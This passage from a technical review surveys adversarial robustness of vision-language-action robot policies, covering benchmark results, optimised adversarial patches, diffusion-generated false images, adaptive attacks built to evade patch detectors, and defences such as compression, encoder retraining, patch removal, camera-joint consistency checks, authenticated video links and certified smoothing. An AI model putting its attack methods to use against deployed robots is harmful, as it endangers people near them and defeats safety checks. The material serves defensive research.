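The four policies rank in the same order in both studies when the starting pose changes, but in the opposite order when the camera position changes. This is probably because Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, so the wrist camera still gave a normal view. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* the affected camera varies, and changes to a wrist camera can't affect a policy that doesn't use one. The networks may also differ, since π0 completed 94% of unaltered tasks in one study and 64% in the other. Even so, a claim that a policy is robust to camera changes evidently means little unless it specifies which camera moved and how far.

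### How long a change lasts

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* separates changes made before the robot starts from those made while it is working. With changes made beforehand, six of the 17 policies did worse under altered observations than under altered objects and layouts. With changes made during the run, all 17 did worse when the objects changed than when the observations did. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 88% of the time when camera frames were dropped, repeated or frozen, but 5% of the time when the target object moved as the gripper approached.

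This doesn't establish that false images are less harmful in general. The observation faults during a run were mostly brief, whereas a moved object usually stayed where it was. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which tests six policies on all 40 tasks, lasting faults were much worse:

| Change | Success rates of the six policies |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Images temporarily blacked out or noisy | 68–86% |
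| One camera view missing or replaced | 10–29% |
| One camera view delayed, frozen or replayed | 17–35% |
| Container closed, or object in an unusual pose | 37–46% |
| Target object deformed | 79–88% |

Here the lasting camera faults reduced performance more than any of the physical changes did. This comparison again depends on which physical changes were tested, because a closed container requires an extra action that the demonstrations may not have included.

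Some policies appear robust because they ignore the images. In *LIBERO-VPro*, the policies still succeeded 81–93% of the time when the target object was masked in the images, probably because the object was in its usual place. A policy that reaches for a memorised position is hard to mislead with a false image of the object, but it will miss the object if someone moves it.

### Training against several kinds of change

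Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0-fast under 17 disturbances to images, instructions, actions and surroundings. They then fine-tuned π0 with a loss that has three parts:

$$\mathcal L(o,a)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03}\mathcal L(o,a+\delta)+\max_{\|\eta\|\le 8/255}\mathcal L(\omega(o)+\eta,\,a)$$

The first term is the normal flow-matching loss. The second uses the small action error $\delta$ that the policy fits worst. The third keeps the correct action but alters the input with a disturbance $\omega$, such as blur or a reworded instruction, and adds worst-case image noise $\eta$. To choose $\omega$ at training step $n$, the method picks the disturbance $i$ with the highest value of

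$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is how much that disturbance has recently raised the loss, $n_i$ is how often the method has used it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to rarely used ones. Training therefore concentrates on harmful disturbances but keeps trying the others.

Guo and colleagues also trained versions with only the input term or only the action term, which shows how far robustness carries over. Actions range from −1 to 1.

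| Change | Size | π0 | Input term only | Action term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image noise | Standard deviation 70 on a 0–255 scale | 51% | 95% | 56% | 94% |
| Dead pixels | 10% of pixels | 21% | 91% | 41% | 94% |
| Image rotation | Up to 20° | 73% | 94% | 64% | 94% |
| Lighting | Random strength and direction | 94% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Extra objects | Three | 93% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
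| Constant action offset | 0.03 | 23% | 37% | 45% | 42% |
| Random action noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | 31% | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| External force | 200 newtons for about five steps, repeatedly | 37% | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| Average of all 17 | – | 63% | 72% | 65% | 77% |

The full method raised average success by 14 points and lowered success on unaltered tasks by only half a point. Nearly all the large gains were on altered inputs, and training had included the same types of disturbance. Success under the external force, which training did not include, rose by less than four points. The action term changes the action the network should copy but adds no images of the situation a wrong action leads to, so it does not train the policy to recover. It is also unclear whether anyone could complete these tasks with a force equal to the weight of 20 kg pushing on the arm.

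Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of disturbance can improve robustness to others, but the averages support this only weakly. Training on altered inputs alone raised average success under the five action disturbances by four points, while training on action errors alone left average success under the six image disturbances almost unchanged.

When fine-tuned with 25 demonstrations per task, the full method outperformed the best alternative by 66 points on a real arm. With 100 demonstrations of one task, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% for π0. These trials included altered images, disturbed motor commands, changed lighting and unclear speech, but no external forces, which could have damaged the robot.

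Fei and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect when they fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations. Success under camera changes rose from 56% to 93%, but success with new starting poses, which the added data didn't include, rose only from 22% to 30%. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that overall success rose from 80% to 92% after training on the same benchmark's altered data. It also warns that visual robustness doesn't necessarily extend to the robot's starting pose.

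In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy that Fei and colleagues fine-tuned on extra data did no better than the version without it. Both averaged 59% under changes made before the run and 64% under changes made during it. Even the fine-tuned policy's advantage under camera changes disappeared, so the training had evidently prepared it for a particular range of views rather than for moved cameras in general.

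The pretrained network also affects which perturbations training helps with. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied the same training method to two pretrained networks. One improved most under camera changes and image noise but didn't improve under altered robot states, where the other improved most.

### Typical variation and the worst case

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared random changes with optimised ones on the same policies. The changes were rotating an object in any direction, moving and adjusting a light, or placing an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. The search for optimised changes used CMA-ES, the same type of evolutionary algorithm as in the layout search described earlier, with ten samples in each of 50 rounds and no access to the policy's weights. The table gives average success rates over four LIBERO suites.

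| Policy | No change | Rotation: random | Rotation: searched | Light: random | Light: searched | Picture: random | Picture: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 44% | 17% | 62% | 37% | 67% | 29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 58% | 32% | 74% | 52% | 79% | 44% |
| UniVLA | 93% | 51% | 12% | 88% | 66% | 86% | 36% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 65% | 14% | 95% | 88% | 88% | 54% |

Rotating the object did the most damage, whether the changes were random or chosen by search. But for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, lights did more harm than pictures when both were random and less when both were chosen by search. Ranking changes by the harm they do under ordinary variation can therefore give the wrong order for attacks.

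The worst cases can also be quite specific. On the Spatial suite, the searched rotations made π0.5 fail 98% of the time. Rotations sampled from a range ten times as wide around them made it fail only 18% of the time, the same rate as random rotations. An average over random orientations would hardly reveal this weakness.

The search allowed any orientation, so some of the rotated objects may have been impossible to handle, and no reference controller attempted the same tasks to rule this out. After training on the worst cases, π0.5 succeeded in 43% of searched rotations, up from 14%, so at least some of the earlier failures were avoidable.

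An attacker might also combine changes. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair. If two changes each removed a fixed share of successes independently, the success rates would satisfy

$$s_{12}\,s_0=s_1\,s_2$$

where $s_0$ is the rate without changes, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the rates with one change, and $s_{12}$ is the rate with both. The pairs generally did more damage than this predicts.

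*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports still larger effects, but some look suspicious. All five policies tested succeeded at least 70% of the time when the researchers changed either the fit between object and container or the colour of an object, but only 9–13% of the time when they changed both. The benchmark has eight tasks, so success rates near one eighth could mean that seven of the tasks had become impossible.

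### Pixels, centimetres and newtons

These benchmarks cannot show that policies are generally more vulnerable to one kind of change than another, because the results depend on how large each change is. Doubling the camera angles or halving the force could reverse the ranking. *RoboSeed* (2026) also cautions that the categories in *LIBERO-Plus* differ in difficulty and composition. In addition, Fei and colleagues removed variants from *LIBERO-Plus* that all or most of their models solved, which makes the easier factors look harder than they were.

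Guo and colleagues tried to make disturbances comparable by expressing each as a percentage of its permitted range. Action noise of 2.5% reduced π0's success to 52%, and 5% made it fail completely, while it tolerated much larger disturbances to images. They therefore call actions the most fragile part of the system, but equal percentages don't produce equal disturbances. Action noise goes straight to the motors, whereas random pixel noise largely cancels out. Optimised pixel changes don't cancel out, and Pan and colleagues needed a budget of only 1.2% to make π0.5 fail nearly every attempt at one task.

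Another rule would be to match changes that cause the same error in the robot's action, compared with the correct action $a^*$ for the original scene $x$ or, after a physical change, for the new scene $x'$:

$$\|\pi(o+\delta)-a^*(x)\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\pi(o')-a^*(x')\|$$

In the ball example, a 1 cm push causes no action error because the policy can correct for it. The rule therefore measures how badly the policy responds to a push, but not the harm the push does by itself. The rule also requires a demonstrator who can act in the altered scene.

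Equal action errors also don't imply an equal risk of failure. Liu, Ruan and colleagues gave their search a large bonus for task failure because a robot can often complete a task in several ways. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between worst-case training loss and success under action noise, but it may be based on only four training settings, and they didn't test whether this relationship holds for images or forces.

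For brief changes, researchers could instead match sensor errors and pushes by the displacement they cause. A single false reading of 1 cm moves the ball by 0.6 cm, and a push of 0.6 cm has the same effect from then on. The two are no longer equivalent when the false readings continue.

Matching sensor and physical changes by the effort and resources they require from an attacker would be more relevant to security. An attacker in the room can move a cup in a moment, while a white-box image attack requires the policy's weights and access to the video stream, but may then work remotely on many robots. These requirements depend on the site and change over time. Liu, Ruan and colleagues equalised one small part of the effort by giving each search the same number of samples.

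A fairer comparison might set the strength of each change so that the demonstrator still succeeds, say, 95% of the time. That would provide a common scale and exclude impossible tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reviewed every altered task for feasibility but didn't adjust the changes to be equally hard.

The outcomes of sensor and physical changes are easier to compare than the changes themselves. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures hazardous contact as well as task success, and a collision is equally serious whether a false image or a misplaced object caused it. Researchers can also compare two policies under an identical change without a common unit, although the camera results show that the policies' ranking may not hold for a different version of the same change.

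## Tests of defences against altered images and patches

A defence against altered images or printed patches succeeds if the policy acts as it would have on the original image. Researchers have tried cleaning the image, retraining the policy and checking the camera against another sensor. All of these can make a robot perform worse when nobody is attacking it, by hiding details it needs or slowing it down, so a useful test measures success with and without an attack. It should also include an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Otherwise, a defence may appear to work only because the attacker never tried to get past it.

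### Compression and adversarial training on a surgical robot

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from uniform brightness to fine checks. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat c=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG's rounding steps are larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice. At the common quality setting of 75, the step is 8 for uniform brightness and about 50 for the finest checks. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255, no pattern's strength can change by more than 24. This is less than half the step for the finest checks, so rounding removes them if they were absent from the original. Brightening the whole block by 10 levels changes its brightness value by 80, or ten steps, so this change survives rounding.

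Adversarial training works on the policy instead. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_\theta(o)-a\|^2+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\|\pi_\theta(o+\delta)-\pi_\theta(o)\|^2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning. The second penalises the largest change in action that an attacker could cause, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

The surgical trials in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* included both defences. The researchers used ACT on the debridement task and recomputed the perturbations at every step of adversarial training, alternating between the three disruptive attacks. The table gives successes in ten trials:

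| Condition | No defence | JPEG, quality 75 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | Not reported | 3 |
| Universal perturbation | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Per-image attack | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Lighting-like attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JPEG compression seemed to help against small pixel changes but not against the lighting-like attack, which alters the whole image smoothly. This fits the rounding argument, though the improvements are small enough to be due to chance.

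Adversarial training made the policy perform worse both without an attack and under the universal perturbation. Without an attack, the retrained policy failed seven of ten trials, mostly because its grasps were imprecise. These results are for $\beta=1$, and larger values further lowered success without an attack. A policy that has learned to ignore small changes in an image may also ignore the small differences that show where the foam is. Al Makdah and colleagues suspected the same trade-off in their simulated vehicle.

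Robustness training does not always substantially reduce performance on unaltered tasks. Guo and colleagues trained π0 on worst-case image noise with almost no loss. But π0 had extensive pretraining and the noise was small, whereas ACT learned from few demonstrations and also had to withstand changes resembling shifts in lighting.

Jin and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks against the compressed images or the retrained policy. The JPEG results may overstate how well compression protects the policy, because an attacker who knows about the compression could include it in the search by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step.

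Compression helps even less against patches. Wang, Han and colleagues tested JPEG at quality 60 and a mild blur against their patch attack on OpenVLA. The policy failed in 81.0% of runs without a defence, 79.2% with JPEG and 80.2% with the blur. The attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount, and the patch's coarse shapes remain after either treatment.

### Retraining the image encoder

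Xu and colleagues developed a defence to go with EDPA, their attack on the encoders of VLAs. They retrain only the visual encoder $\mathcal E$, using the original encoder $\mathcal E_0$ as a teacher:

$$\min_{\mathcal E}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\|\mathcal E(v)-\mathcal E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\|\mathcal E(v_p)-\mathcal E_0(v)\|^2\Big]$$

The new encoder should give both a normal image $v$ and $v_p$, the same image with a patch, the representation that the original encoder gives $v$. Training alternates between improving the patch and improving the encoder, and the patch restarts from random noise every 1,000 rounds so that the encoder doesn't learn to handle only one pattern. The rest of the VLA is unchanged, and the method adds no computation while the robot is running.

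The table gives OpenVLA's success rates, converted from the reported failure rates. UPA is the earlier attack on the direction of movement.

| Patch | Original encoder, all suites | Retrained, all suites | Retrained, Spatial | Retrained, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% | 82% | 51% |
| Random noise | 53% | 73% | 81% | 50% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34% | 61% | 9% |
| UPA | 3% | 39% | 53% | 13% |
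| UADA | 3% | 22% | 35% | 3% |

Retraining made random patches harmless but lowered performance on normal images by about 1.5 points. It evidently removed the damage caused by a patch being unfamiliar, but only part of the damage caused by optimised patterns. It helped very little on long tasks.

After the encoder was retrained on EDPA patches, UADA became the most damaging attack in every suite. An attacker who could choose among these three patches would therefore reduce OpenVLA's success rate to 22%. The worst case could be lower, since the paper doesn't report results for patches optimised against the retrained encoder.

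### Preparing for ordinary image faults

Other researchers train policies to cope with noise, blur or dirty lenses, and hope this gives broader protection. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy has to be sensitive to details in normal images but insensitive to them in damaged ones, so training on both at once pulls the weights in conflicting directions. They fine-tune first on altered inputs of increasing severity, starting with instructions and moving on to images, and then on normal data.

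The two-stage training helped most with altered instructions. On the kinds it had trained on, OpenVLA's average success rose from 47% to 68%. On the image changes it had trained on, success rose from 47% to 51%, and on new ones it stayed at 69%. Training on normal and altered data together gave 51% on the familiar image changes and 67% on the new ones, so the two-stage design made little difference for images. Success with a patch of random noise rose from 50% to 58%, but the study did not test optimised patches.

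Protection again depended on which changes the training emphasised. When Xie and colleagues compared their method with that of Guo and colleagues on OpenVLA, their own policy succeeded less often under strong random noise (1% against 61%) but more often under altered colours (69% against 38%). In two tasks on a real arm, their training raised success under altered images from 29 to 42 of 60 trials, while success without alterations fell from 18 to 16 of 20.

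*StableVLA*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes the network's design. The encoder describes each region of an image with many numbers, or channels. A new filter measures how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ varies together across the regions $n$ and turns the result into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\tau\sum_n q_{ni}\,x_{nj}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the channel values, $q$ is a learned transformation of them and $\tau$ is a learned scale. Channels that describe the same object should vary together, unlike random noise. Fu and colleagues expect gates near zero for noise, although the formula gives one half when the sum is zero. The filter would then weaken noisy channels relative to the others but not remove them. A parallel path carries the unfiltered details needed for precise movements.

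Without extra training data, the filter raised average success across the four LIBERO suites from 40% to 67% under the strongest image faults. Success on normal images stayed at about 96%. When the researchers smeared oil on the lens of a real two-armed robot, the policy's success rate fell by 0 to 20 percentage points, compared with 10 to 30 points for the same design without the filter. The paper also reports smaller average losses than for π0.5, but π0.5 started from a higher success rate and still succeeded more often in all four tasks, even with oil on the lens.

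These faults resemble some of the cruder sensor attacks, such as blurring the image, but not optimised perturbations. The filter assumes that faults are unrelated to the objects in the scene, whereas an optimised perturbation may be related to them. The main experiments included no adversarial attacks.

### Removing a patch during a run

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits the suspicious part of the image and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It has to find the patch without knowing what it looks like, and it uses the policy's attention, which is how much weight the network gives to each region of the image, as a guide.

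A patch tends to attract attention and stay in one place. The program therefore keeps a running average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the attention to each region $i$, and gives high scores to regions where $\mu_i/\sigma_i$ is large. The robot's own arm attracts steady attention too. From the joint readings, the known shape of the arm and the camera's position, the program works out how much of each region the robot should cover, $G_i$ between 0 and 1, and reduces the score accordingly:

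$$E_i\;\propto\;Z_i\,e^{-G_i}$$

$Z_i$ is the steadiness score after subtracting its lowest value. A region that the robot covers completely keeps 37% of its score. The program selects up to five of the highest-scoring regions.

Some of these may contain the object the robot has to pick up, so the program tests edits before using one. It has nine, including grey fill, blur and inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours into the area. For each edited image, it runs the policy and calculates

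$$J=r+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

where $r$ is the share of attention that the area loses, $\Delta H$ is the fall in the policy's uncertainty about its next action and $s$ is a scale set on normal images. An edit qualifies only if a different kind of edit to the same area leaves attention to the rest of the scene almost the same. The program applies the qualifying edit with the highest $J$, subject to some final safety checks, or leaves the image alone.

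The program runs this search every 20 control steps. Between searches, it keeps applying the chosen edit, but drops it if the robot moves into the area or the policy stops producing valid actions. It also stores up to three recent areas for 120 steps and tests them again alongside new ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenVLA in LIBERO with UADA patches at three positions for each starting state. They also tested a scrambled patch, which has the same pixels as the UADA patch in random order. They compared their method with PAD, which finds patches with a separate segmentation network and blacks them out. Each suite had 60 runs per patch condition and 20 without a patch.

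| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 85% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| No patch, RECLAIM | 85% | 85% | 70% | 30% | 68% |
| Scrambled patch, no defence | 70% | 83% | 82% | 43% | 70% |
| Scrambled patch, RECLAIM | 63% | 87% | 77% | 18% | 61% |
| UADA patch, no defence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UADA patch, PAD | 27% | 62% | 57% | 18% | 40.8% |
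| UADA patch, RECLAIM | 38% | 70% | 65% | 38% | 52.9% |

RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the success rate lost to the attack. The researchers tested APEX, another patch remover, only on the Object and Goal suites, where it reached 47.5% success, compared with 67.5% for RECLAIM. The paper also reports at least one success on 95% of the tasks. This doesn't require a high success rate, because each task had six runs, and a policy that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed at least once in six runs about 95% of the time.

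Keeping an edit in place mattered more than choosing the best edit. Success was still 47.9% when inpainting was the only edit allowed, but only 4.2% when the program searched afresh at every step without memory. In the latter case, the edited areas also matched the patch much less closely.

The program did the most harm in the Long suite. Without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of only four runs, but it also fell by 25 points with either a scrambled patch or a plain grey one. The program probably edits something useful at some point in a long task, or interferes at a delicate moment.

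Against two other attacks, EDPA and the representation patch of Lu and colleagues, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate to 54–55%, but against UPA it reached only 38%. With a second VLA, NORA, the defence raised the success rate under UADA from 37% to 40%, compared with 61% without a patch.

All the patches were made before the defence ran, and the researchers tested no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the method could optimise a patch to avoid attracting steady attention, or place one where the arm often covers it. We don't know how much damage such a patch could still do.

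### Whether the delay suits real-time control

On a powerful graphics processor, OpenVLA took an average of 265 milliseconds per control step without a defence, 549 with RECLAIM and 2,420 with PAD. RECLAIM therefore allowed fewer than two actions a second, compared with fewer than four without a defence. The Robomimic policies issue 20 actions a second.

The average also includes long pauses for full searches, which took 5.9 seconds each, compared with 263 milliseconds for an ordinary step. In 5.9 seconds, a robot running at 20 steps a second would take 117 steps, about as many as in an average demonstration of the Can task. The simulator pauses during the search, but a real can may roll away. The ball on the domed tray would leave the demonstrated range long before the search finished.

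A robot that sorts stationary objects could stop and hold its position every 20 steps, though this would slow it considerably. The method in this form doesn't suit a robot that catches moving objects, works beside people or presses a needle into tissue. A second processor could run the search while the robot keeps moving, but the result would show the scene as it was six seconds earlier. That might be acceptable for a patch lying on a table but useless for one on a moving object. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with patches that stayed in one position in the image.

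### Checking the camera against the joints

Earlier studies noticed that many optimised patches resemble part of a robot. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use this resemblance to detect them. The joint readings show where the gripper is, so an image that seems to show it elsewhere is suspect.

Their program projects the known shape of the wrist and gripper into the camera image to find the regions where they should appear. From normal images, it has learned the typical encoder output for regions with and without the robot. It gives each region $k$ a weight $w_k$ according to how much it resembles the robot, with all the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

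$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest place where the robot should be. If all the weight lies on the real gripper, $D$ is zero. If a patch ten regions away attracts a tenth of the weight, $D$ is about 3.2. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program finds the pixels that contribute most to it and makes the encoder ignore those regions, one after another, until $D$ is back below the threshold.

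The researchers set the threshold without using any attacks. The defence flagged 98% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 94% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of normal images. At 1.7%, a 200-step run would have about three false alarms, but these did little harm, since OpenVLA averaged 68% success on normal images with and without the defence. Under the UADA attack, the defence raised OpenVLA's success from zero to 64%. The VLA-Hijack attack, which suppresses the encoder's response to the real arm, reduced π0's success to 21%, and the defence brought it back to 89%.

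On a real robot arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 with a patch, and 16 with both the patch and the defence. The paper calls the method lightweight but gives no running time.

Wang, Xu and Li also tested two adaptive attacks, which makes their evidence stronger than that for the other defences here. They added a term to the UADA objective that either kept the robot's appearance to the encoder intact or directly lowered $D$:

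$$\max_p\;\big[L_{\text{UADA}}(p)-\lambda D(p)\big]$$

The patch still made the robot fail when $\lambda$ was small, but the program detected it. A large $\lambda$ made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more damage than random noise. This result is for UADA on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite, and a different attack might offer a better trade-off between damage and detectability.

The researchers acknowledge that a patch could go undetected if it changes how an object looks to the policy without affecting the robot's appearance. The check also relies on accurate joint readings, so an attacker who controls the robot's computer could falsify both the readings and the camera images. A camera knocked out of position also raises $D$, which the operator may want to know about, but it means that an alarm doesn't prove there has been an attack.

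### Images with a different meaning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many reinforcement learning defences look strong in tests because the attacks make only small pixel changes, which barely alter what an image shows. A defence that removes noise can recover a pedestrian who is still visible under it, but not if the attacker supplies a clean, realistic image of an empty road.

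Their attack, SHIFT, generates such images with a diffusion model that has learned what normally follows a given history of images and actions. Each denoising round also moves the image towards one that will cause a bad decision:

$$\tilde s_{i-1}=\text{denoise}(\tilde s_i\mid\text{history})-\sigma_i^2\,\nabla\log Q\big(s,\pi(\tilde s_i)\big)+\text{noise}$$

$Q$ is the long-run value of an action in the true state $s$. The attacker changes the false image $\tilde s$ to lower $Q$, and a second network keeps the image realistic. One version of SHIFT continues from the true history, while the other continues from the false images that the policy has already received, so that the false images are consistent with one another.

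The table shows the results of attacks on DP-DQN, a defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from recent images. The tests use Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, in which an undefended policy scores 34.1 without an attack.

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| Gradient attack, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
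| Rotating the image by 1° | 27.2 | 27% |
| SHIFT, true history | 21.8 | 23% |
| SHIFT, false history | 10.6 | 51% |

A budget 15 times as large hardly helped the gradient attack, while SHIFT changed up to half of all actions. Sun and colleagues conclude that current defences seem strong because the attacks used to test them are weak. They assume a powerful attacker who has access to the policy and its defences and receives the true state at every step.

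The argument concerns defended policies, because undefended robot policies already fail under small perturbation budgets, as π0.5 did. For defended policies, the surgical trials of compression suggest the same conclusion as SHIFT.

Transferring SHIFT to a robot arm would take more work. A cloned policy has no $Q$, so the attacker would need another way to measure how bad an action is. The attacker would also have to produce matching images for two cameras and keep them consistent with the joint readings.

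This consistency requirement suggests a partial defence. Sun and colleagues describe a trilemma in which existing attacks can achieve only two of three goals: changing what the image shows, fitting the previous observations and staying close to the truth. A false history that fits the previous observations drifts from the truth, so a single true image can expose it.

Wang, Xu and Li tested defences against an attack that adds a realistic second arm to the robot's camera image. On OpenVLA, four of the five detectors that used only the image were barely better than guessing, and the fifth was only moderately good. A check that compared the arm in the image with the robot's joint readings rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a normal one 97% of the time. With the defence, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 4% to 60%. The check would probably miss an image that shows the arm correctly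 but has an object, such as a can, removed.

### Second cameras and authenticated links

Simply feeding a policy images from two cameras gives limited protection, though a true image from one might expose a false one from the other. Xu and colleagues tested two VLAs that use two cameras, adding a separate EDPA patch to each camera's images. Average success fell from 97% to 35% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 85% to 54% for π0. For OpenVLA, which uses one camera, it fell from 75% to zero. The extra view may have helped, but the three models also differ in design and training.

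Other results show that a second camera can add a weak point. The *DRIFT* patch disabled π0 through the wrist view alone. A policy always trained with two views may also be unable to work with one, and the policies in *LIBERO-VPro* usually failed when they lost a view.

A separate program could compare the views before they reach the policy. A point in one image must lie on a line in the other that the cameras' positions determine, so an object that appears in only one view is suspicious unless something blocks it in the other. This would catch a laser aimed at one lens or a false image on one data link, but not a printed patch, because both cameras record it correctly. The comparison must happen before any software merges the views, as the scratched stereo lens showed.

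Authentication protects the data link itself. The camera and the policy's computer share a secret key $K$. For each image $I$ with sequence number $n$, the camera computes a short code

$$m=\text{MAC}_K(I,n)$$

and sends it along. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a valid code for an altered image, and the sequence number prevents the reuse of old ones. Unlike image filters, this works equally well for a change of one pixel and for a completely invented scene.

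It would block the surgical attacks that Jin and colleagues studied, which enter through the networked video stream, as long as the attacker can't reach the image before the camera computes the code. The same would be true of SHIFT if it used that route.

| Attack | Authenticated link | Comparing two cameras | Comparing camera and joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered on the data link | Stops it | Detects it if the other view is honest | Detects it if the robot appears in the wrong place |
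| Light, sound or radio waves aimed at one camera | No protection | Detects large disagreements | Detects it if the robot appears in the wrong place |
| Printed patch or textured object | No protection | No protection | Detected most of the patches tested |
| Moved object or push | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Authentication lets a robot reject a false image but can't recover the true one. An attacker who corrupts every message can still leave the robot without a view, so the robot needs a safe way to stop. In surgery, holding still with a needle in the tissue may be safer than pulling back, and the designers have to choose between them before an attack happens.

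## Proofs of robustness and what they cover

A defence that withstands every attack its designers tried may still fail against one they didn't think of. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a defined set can change a stated property of the policy's behaviour. The main proofs for large networks rely on adding random noise to the image or covering parts of it.

### Smoothing a single decision

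Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which outputs the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The output of $g$ then stays the same under every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

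$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a network outputs either "close" or "open" for a gripper. With noise of $\sigma=0.25$, it outputs "close" for 90% of the noisy copies and "open" for the other 10%. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=0.32$.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits these percentages. An attack $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations. This shift does the most damage to a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. That classifier outputs "close" for a share $\Phi(1.28-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the shifted cloud, which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|$ reaches 0.32. No other classifier with the same percentages can do worse, so the proof works for any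 architecture.

For camera images, this radius is small. Spread evenly over the 42,336 values in the Robomimic images, it allows a change of 0.0016 per value, a fortieth of the budget that Kalra and colleagues mostly used. Certifying that budget with the same percentages would require a $\sigma$ of about 10, ten times the full range of a pixel, and the noise would hide the scene. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

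Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples. At 265 milliseconds per sample, OpenVLA's speed in the patch-removal tests, one decision would take more than seven hours without parallel processing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough if the model's outputs are sorted into discrete classes, such as commands to a service robot. At the same speed, one decision would still take between 27 seconds and four and a half minutes.

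### An opponent who reacts over time

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) show in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the formula for a single image can't be applied to a whole run, even if noise is added to every image. The single-image proof relies on the attack shifting the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape. In a run, the noise in the first image affects the robot's first movement. An attacker who watches that movement learns something about the noise and can use it to choose how to change the second image. The combined distribution over both images is then no longer a shifted normal distribution.

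Kumar and colleagues prove a replacement. The policy adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on it once, without averaging. Suppose that without an attack it completes the task with probability at least $p$ despite the noise. Under any attack whose changes $\delta_t$ satisfy $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le B$, it still succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

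The first main step of the proof shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because some non-random strategy does at least as much damage. The second shows that the worst case for any non-random strategy is no worse than the worst case for an attacker who uses the whole budget to change one number in the first observation. Normally distributed noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the remaining budget matters, not how the attacker divides it.

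If a robot succeeds 95% of the time with the noise, its guaranteed success rate is 74% for $B=\sigma$, 36% for $B=2\sigma$ and 9% for $B=3\sigma$. Applying the same bound to different reward thresholds gives a guarantee on the expected total reward. These guarantees hold even if individual actions change, which is an advantage over certificates that become useless when a single action changes.

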